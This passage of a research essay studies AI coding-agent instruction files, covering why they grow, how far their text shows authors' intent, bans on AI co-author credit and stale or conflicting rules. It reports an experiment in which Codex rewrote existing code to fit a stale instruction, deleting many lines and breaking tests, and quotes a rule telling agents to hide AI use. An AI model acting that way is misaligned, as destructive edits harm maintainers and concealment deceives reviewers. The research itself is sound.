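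If forgetting is the cause, maintainers should delete new instructions more readily than old ones. Chakrabarti found that they do, with the chance of deletion halving about every 3.1 commits. As an invented example of why that leads to growth, suppose that maintainers add five instructions in every commit and that each new instruction has a 6% chance of deletion at the next commit.

- If the chance stays at 6%, every instruction goes eventually. The file stops growing at about 83 instructions (5 / 0.06), where deletions match additions.
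- If the chance halves every 3.1 commits, it shrinks so fast that only about a quarter of instructions are ever deleted. Of every five additions, almost four stay for good, and the file keeps growing.

The expected number of instructions after *t* commits is roughly *A* × *S* × *t*, where *A* is the number added per commit and *S* is the share that is never deleted. Chakrabarti estimates *S* at 74.5%, excluding mass rewrites.

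Older instructions are less likely to be deleted, whereas the opposite should be true if instructions were deleted mainly because they became outdated. Longer files do seem to get less attention per instruction, but the decline with age remains after controlling for length. People also delete their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, as one would expect if authors better remember why they wrote them. However, anyone who writes a draft and corrects it over the next few commits will also delete mostly new lines, so the decline with age alone does not prove that people keep old instructions because they have forgotten the reasons for them.

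Chakrabarti therefore tested it in an experiment. Agents maintained instructions for writing tasks. They could not see the tasks' requirements and learned only from vague reports of failures. Some agents could attach comments recording why they had added each instruction. After 51 rounds, their instruction sets were 1.4% larger than the reference set, while those of agents without comments were 211.3% larger. Both groups met only 44.0% of the requirements, whereas the reference instructions met 85.6% in a separate check.

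Stronger models accumulated more surplus text when they had no comments. In a test with one run per task, Claude Haiku 4.5 ended 68% above the reference and Claude Opus 5 ended 572% above it. If agents in real projects behave similarly, the files will get longer as agents make a growing share of the edits.

Maintainers can use HTML comments in CLAUDE.md to record the reasons for instructions without lengthening the prompt, but few projects record them anywhere. Chakrabarti found reasons for only 0.9% of instructions. Files that had them went through 33% fewer mass rewrites.

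## What the text can show about its author's intent

Sorting directives by who benefits is a judgment about their effects, which the author may not have wanted. Public files show what the author wanted less often than they seem to.

### Four steps from text to motive

Suppose a researcher finds the line "Name the AI tool you used in the pull request" in the imaginary Tidemark file and concludes that the maintainers wrote it to make their own reviewing easier. That conclusion takes four steps, and each needs different evidence:

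| Step | Evidence it needs | What a scrape of public files supplies |
|---|---|---|
| The text exists | a copy of the file from a known date | all of it |
| Someone chose the text | signs that a person wrote the line, or read it and kept it | the account that committed the line |
| They chose it for a purpose | a reason from the author, or a record from the time | nothing, unless the author wrote the reason down |
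| The purpose favors a particular party | knowledge of whom the author meant to help | sometimes the name of a party |

An instruction file's text may not show what the person who committed it intended, because that person may have taken it from a generator, a tool or another project. Cai and colleagues asked 99 developers how they create rule files and allowed several answers. The most common answer, given by 71.72%, was generating rules with AI and then refining them. Another 38.38% copy rules from other projects or templates and modify them, and 35.35% write them from scratch. A developer who accepts a forty-line draft and corrects three lines has chosen to use the file, but has not chosen the other 37 lines in the same sense. Text can also appear to come from someone who didn't write it, as when a project's template puts hidden text into every contributor's pull request.

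The fourth step depends on the third, since a directive can benefit someone by accident. For example, a rule that agents must run all the tests before each commit earns money for the company that rents test servers to the project, but nobody would conclude that the maintainers wrote the rule for that company.

### Directives without reasons

In the census, on average, 74.0% of a repository's directives give no reason. A language model labeled whether each directive gives a reason, and Zarzycki's human check did not cover that label. The percentage also depends heavily on what counts as a reason; Chakrabarti found reasons for only 0.9% of instructions.

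Many directives, such as `npm install`, have an obvious purpose even when the file doesn't explain them. A missing reason matters when a directive could plausibly serve several purposes, and a project's history often doesn't show which one was intended. Cai and colleagues gave three language models 1,540 changes to rules, each with its commit message and a list of the other files in the commit, and told them to answer "unclear" unless the evidence was direct. All three models found a clear reason for only 504 of the changes (32.7%). A looser standard would have produced more reasons, but also more guesses.

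Even those 504 reasons mostly describe what prompted a change, such as a new module or an upgraded library, not whom it was meant to help. Cai and colleagues also inferred one of the six categories, correction of an AI error, partly from the wording of the change. They put a change in this category if it had a fix-related commit message or added a negative constraint such as "Do NOT". But maintainers can forbid something that no agent has done, so a prohibition doesn't prove an earlier mistake.

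### One line, several purposes

About 129 files in the census tell agents not to credit an AI tool in commit messages, typically by leaving out the co-author line that some agents add. At least five purposes fit that directive:

| Possible purpose | Who gains | Related text one might find |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a legal check | the contributor and the project | a contributor license agreement |
| Keep the history tidy | people who read the history | limits on the length and format of messages |
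| Deny a company free advertising | the project | a ban on other product names |
| Keep a person responsible | the maintainers | a rule that contributors must understand their code |
| Hide the use of AI | the contributor | a ban on mentioning AI anywhere else |

People have given most of these reasons in public. The Kubernetes steering committee cited its license agreement and the risk of advertising. One participant in the Python forum thread *Should Claude Code's usage be described in the code/docs somewhere?* understood that Kubernetes would also check the addresses in co-author lines against its license agreements, which would block such commits. *Remove Co-Authored-By from Claude Code Commits*, a guide for users, mentions cluttered logs, automated attribution rules and commit style. A second-hand example of concealment appears in the blog post *banning all Anthropic employees*, which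 quotes an instruction it attributes to Anthropic. The instruction bans co-author lines in public repositories and includes the sentence "Do not blow your cover."

If all five purposes would lead to the same line, the line cannot help anyone choose between them. Other text in the repository sometimes can. Suppose a researcher thinks that 10% of the projects with this ban want to hide their use of AI. The researcher then finds that one of them also forbids any mention of AI in pull requests. Suppose that 80% of the projects with something to hide would write that second rule, and 10% of the others would. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this project wants to hide its use of AI is

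(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 47%

The second rule is strong evidence, yet it still leaves the question about even.

In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) found 15 files in their sample that address credit for AI. Six tell the agent to leave it out, which they interpret as suppressing transparency. One directive is that "Nothing carries AI attribution", whether in commits, pull requests or anywhere else. A rule that broad fits concealment better than a license check. But Gao and colleagues did not look at the projects' contribution guidelines, and a project with a narrower ban may require disclosure elsewhere, as Kubernetes does.

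Strict enforcement doesn't show a rule's purpose either. In March 2026, Byrne (2026, *ci*) added an automatic check to ComfyUI, an image-generation tool, that rejects pull requests if they list any of more than a dozen coding agents as a co-author. The rule was clearly deliberate, since someone had to build the check. Byrne's commit message explains how contributors can remove the co-author lines but not why they should.

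### Commands that describe old code

A directive may also be out of date. Xu and Wu give the example "Use print() for progress messages". The line is worded as a command, but it records how the code looked when someone wrote it. If the team later switches to a logging library, the line no longer describes the code. A survey would still count it as a rule about code conventions, even if nobody on the project wanted agents to follow it.

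Outdated lines turn up in well-run projects. After Supabase, a database platform, moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React framework, one of its skill files listed version 18 for another 13 days. For 24 days, an AGENTS.md file in OpenAI's Codex repository contained an instruction to update a document that no longer existed. Xu and Wu also cite a study by Treude and Baltes in which an automatic checker flagged references to missing code in the instruction files of 23.0% of 356 public repositories.

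Xu and Wu tested how agents respond to a sentence in the instruction file that gives existing code precedence. They used 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file and the code disagreed. Each new feature required four or five choices between two conventions, such as whether to store money as whole cents or as decimals. The experiment included 16 kinds of choice, each in both directions, so that a model's general preference for one convention would not affect the result. Claude Code and Codex each built every feature twice with the sentence and twice without it, for a total of 320 runs.

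| Result | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the instruction file | 90.1% | – |
| Choices that followed the code, Claude Code | 7.5% | 94.4% |
| Choices that followed the code, Codex | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs in which Codex rewrote existing code | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 89.4% | 100% |

When Codex rewrote existing code to match the file, it removed a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of the 20 runs. Claude Code never rewrote existing code, but in one reply it said the existing modules "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were at fault.

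The experiment shows how agents treat a stale line. It cannot show what real authors mean, because Xu and Wu wrote the files and decided that the code was right. In a real project, the same mismatch can arise when the file states what the team wants and the code is out of date. For example, a team that plans to move from `print` to logging might change the instruction file first so that new code follows the new convention.

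Dates can often show whether a line that doesn't match the code is stale or describes a plan. The line is probably stale if the code changed after someone wrote it, and probably a plan if it is newer than the code. A survey that downloads only the current files doesn't have these dates, but anyone can find them by cloning the repository with its history.

### Two files, two formatters

Dawarich's AGENTS.md calls for the formatter Prettier, while its CLAUDE.md calls for Biome. Both lines are plain imperatives, so their wording doesn't show which formatter the project prefers. Someone may have switched formatters and updated only one file, or two people may each have written the file for their own agent, so a researcher can't assume that the maintainers had a single intention.

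Dawarich is not a freak case, but such differences are less alarming than they first appear. Shanto and colleagues sorted their 386 pairs of sections on the same topic into four groups:

| Relation between the two sections | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same guidance in different words | 126 | 32.6% |
| Different but compatible guidance | 198 | 51.3% |
| Divergent guidance | 62 | 16.1% |
| Direct contradiction | 0 | 0% |

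Two people independently labelled the pairs of sections, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.85. They counted guidance as divergent if an agent would behave differently depending on which section it followed. Since about half of the pairs covered different parts of a project, some of the divergence may be deliberate.

The 16.1% is a share of section pairs, not of repositories. If two files shared ten topics and each pair had an independent 16.1% chance of diverging, 83% of such repositories would have at least one divergence. The real share is probably lower, because divergent sections are likely to cluster in neglected projects. In the census, only 598 of the 6,006 repositories with instruction files (10%) keep separate text in both root files. Most projects therefore cannot have this kind of divergence, though they can still contain lines by several people who wanted different things.

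### The case for reading intent from text

None of this makes the text worthless as evidence. People seldom write a specific, inconvenient rule for no reason, and some write the reason next to it. Gao and colleagues collected several examples:

- A settings file blocks the command `git reset` because destructive resets have lost work "multiple times".
- A project limits agents to ten pull requests a day per operator so that human reviewers can keep up.
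- Another project bans AI-written replies to reviewers because they undermine the human interaction that code review depends on.

The limit on pull requests completes both the third and fourth steps because it states its purpose and whom it protects. A maintainer could have copied such a reason along with the rule, or an agent could have drafted it, but a stated reason is still far better evidence of intent than the rule alone.

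Repeated edits are another sign of attention. Maintainers or their agents changed 81.8% of the instruction sets in the census after creating them, which suggests that most of the files are not abandoned drafts. But an edit to one line does not show that anyone reread the others. If Chakrabarti is right that people keep old instructions because they have forgotten what they were for, maintainers may least understand the lines that have stayed the same through many edits to the file. A change to a line's wording is better evidence of attention to that line, because whoever made the change had to read it.

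The timing of edits can also suggest a motive. Shanto and colleagues found that 48.2% of updates to Copilot instructions came within 14 days of an agent's pull request that had failed or needed heavy review. In many cases maintainers were probably fixing whatever went wrong, but in a busy repository nearly every edit follows some failed pull request within two weeks. Shanto and colleagues caution that these associations do not establish why developers updated the files.

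In *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents*, Treude, Baltes and Cheong (2026) try to infer developers' ethical values from instruction files. They argue that developers choose the ethical concerns that matter in their projects and turn them into instructions. They searched for AGENTS.md files with possible ethical guidance, inspected 25 repositories and present six examples. The home-automation project Home Assistant asks for non-discriminatory language and for writing that suits non-native English speakers. Another project tells agents to avoid "moral lectures or unsolicited opinions".

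Treude and colleagues' argument is most convincing where the guidance is specific. In GitHub's `awesome-copilot` repository, an instruction to build fair systems comes with a list of names from different cultures and an instruction to check whether equally qualified people with different names get different results. To write this, someone had to think about how discrimination would show up in software. By contrast, Treude and colleagues doubt that an agent could tell what to do from another project's instruction to "follow all guidelines for ethical AI".

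But `awesome-copilot` is a collection of instructions for other people to use, so the names show what one contributor thought others should test, not what GitHub wants from agents that work on the collection. Treude and colleagues acknowledge that some ethical guidance may be "box-ticking". They offer their six examples as a reason for further research and don't use them to measure how common such guidance is.

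Gao and colleagues used two language models to compare 40,079 configuration files from 8,893 repositories with Australia's eight AI Ethics Principles. They found at least one matching statement in 39.4% of files and 61.5% of repositories. Accountability was the most common principle, appearing in 20.6% of files, and human, social and environmental wellbeing was the least common, appearing in 0.6%.

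These figures measure content, and Gao and colleagues say a matching statement may reflect good engineering rather than an ethical motive. The 93 fairness files they examined in detail covered accessibility, plain language and translation, and none dealt with discrimination or bias. One translation rule was to add every new label in all 11 of a program's languages. A developer might write that rule out of concern for people who don't read English, or to sell the program in more countries.

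### What project discussions add

The best public evidence of purpose is often in the discussion before a file was added. In October 2025 a developer known as Sjors proposed a ten-line AGENTS.md for Bitcoin Core that would have had agents add `Assisted-by` lines to their commits. Sjors stated the purpose at the start of *doc: add AGENTS.md*, saying that the information could help reviewers, especially when a pull request came from a new contributor. Sjors later explained that reviewers can waste time on serious review before they realize the code makes no sense. These statements complete all four steps, with reviewers as the intended beneficiaries.

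The other participants saw different purposes in the same ten lines. maflcko thought the goal was to tag obviously careless submissions, and argued that anyone who failed to read their own commit messages had only themselves to blame. glozow suggested automatically closing pull requests with the tag, which would have used it to filter out submissions rather than to inform reviewers. waketraindev worried about disclosure without the contributor's consent. kanzure called the change "subversive" to a developer's tools but also saw the logic of protecting reviewers' time.

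Sjors took kanzure's objection further. An anonymous developer might use a language model to disguise their writing style and forget to delete the line. An opponent could then use the time of the commit to demand records from the AI company and identify the developer. A rule meant to help reviewers could seriously harm a contributor. Nobody could have learned from the ten lines that their author had considered this.

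maflcko closed the proposal after four days because of the controversy. A scrape of instruction files would therefore find no trace of it, even though it is one of the best-documented cases of intent. If the project had accepted the file, the record would still have shown several intentions, because two of its supporters approved it mainly as harmless and possibly useful.

Discussions are also unrepresentative. People argue about contentious rules and accept routine ones without comment, and a maintainer who commits a file directly may leave no discussion. People who explain their rules in public may give the reasons that sound best. In a related warning, the Apache Software Foundation tells projects that some rules in an AGENTS.md imply "a check that is not happening". For example, a file might require human review in a project that merges agents' work without it.

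### Asking developers

Asking people about their instructions can reveal purposes they never wrote down. One respondent told Cai and colleagues about a rule that the agent address the user by a special title. If the agent stops using the title, the respondent knows it has lost part of its instructions. A researcher categorizing a line such as "Address the user as Captain" from the text alone would probably label it a joke or a matter of tone.

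Self-reports and file histories can seem to conflict. In the survey, 77.78% of respondents said correcting AI errors was a main trigger for changing rules, but it accounted for only 32 of the 504 changes with a clear reason (6.35%). Cai and colleagues suggest that developers remember frustrating errors more readily. That may be so, but the first figure is also a percentage of developers, while the second is a percentage of changes. If 100 developers each made 20 changes, one of them to correct an error, all 100 could truthfully choose correction as a trigger, although it would explain only 5% of the changes.

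The two groups of developers also differed. The changes came from 55 of the study's 83 projects, and most of the 83 had only one or two contributors. The survey went to developers who had committed rule files in a much wider range of repositories. Of the 2,140 invitations that arrived, 99 (4.6%) led to usable answers. The questions covered how developers create rules, what prompts them to change them and what effects they see, but not whom a rule was for.

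### Coders who label the beneficiary

A third method is to have independent coders label the beneficiary directly. The nearest existing work is by Gao and colleagues, who recorded every party that a passage explicitly mentions and marked a file "cannot infer" if it named none. Developers appear in 77% of the accountability files, and users of the finished software in 63% of the fairness files. However, an instruction can mention a party without being meant to benefit it. For example, "Ask the user before you push" mentions the user but may exist to protect the shared repository. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that instructions may help people who aren't named. One person assigned most of the party labels, and the study reports no agreement score for them.

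A codebook for beneficiaries could be short:

```
Unit: one directive, read with the section around it.

Who would lose most if this line disappeared?
  A  the person running the agent
  B  the project's maintainers or reviewers
  C  people who use the finished software
  D  a project or company that gains publicity
  E  cannot tell

What is the label based on?
  1  a reason in the file
  2  another document or discussion in the project
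  3  the coder's own judgment
```

Tidemark's instruction to install dependencies would get A3, and its request to add "Made with Tidemark" to other people's READMEs would get D3. The limit of ten pull requests a day would get B1. A ban on AI co-author lines that gives no reason should get E3, and a coder who gave it B3 would be guessing. The second question matters as much as the first, because a finding that 20% of directives fall in category B would mean little if nearly all of them were B3.

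Two people should label each directive independently, without seeing the project's name where possible, since a well-known company's name might make them suspect promotion. They should also be free to use E often, because coders who must name a beneficiary will name one even when the text doesn't show who benefits, and the results would then understate how often that happens. Agreement may be low at first, given how often Zarzycki and the models disagreed even about a statement's subject.

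High agreement between coders would show that they see the same beneficiary, but they could all be wrong about the author's intent. To check, researchers could write to the people who committed a sample of the lines, ask an open question about why each line is there, and compare the answers with the coders' labels. This would give an error rate for each category, which they could use to correct the totals for a larger survey. At the response rate that Cai and colleagues achieved, getting 200 answers would take about 4,300 invitations. The method would work worst for promotional directives, because the people who wrote them have the most reason to ignore the question or to answer that they only wanted to help.
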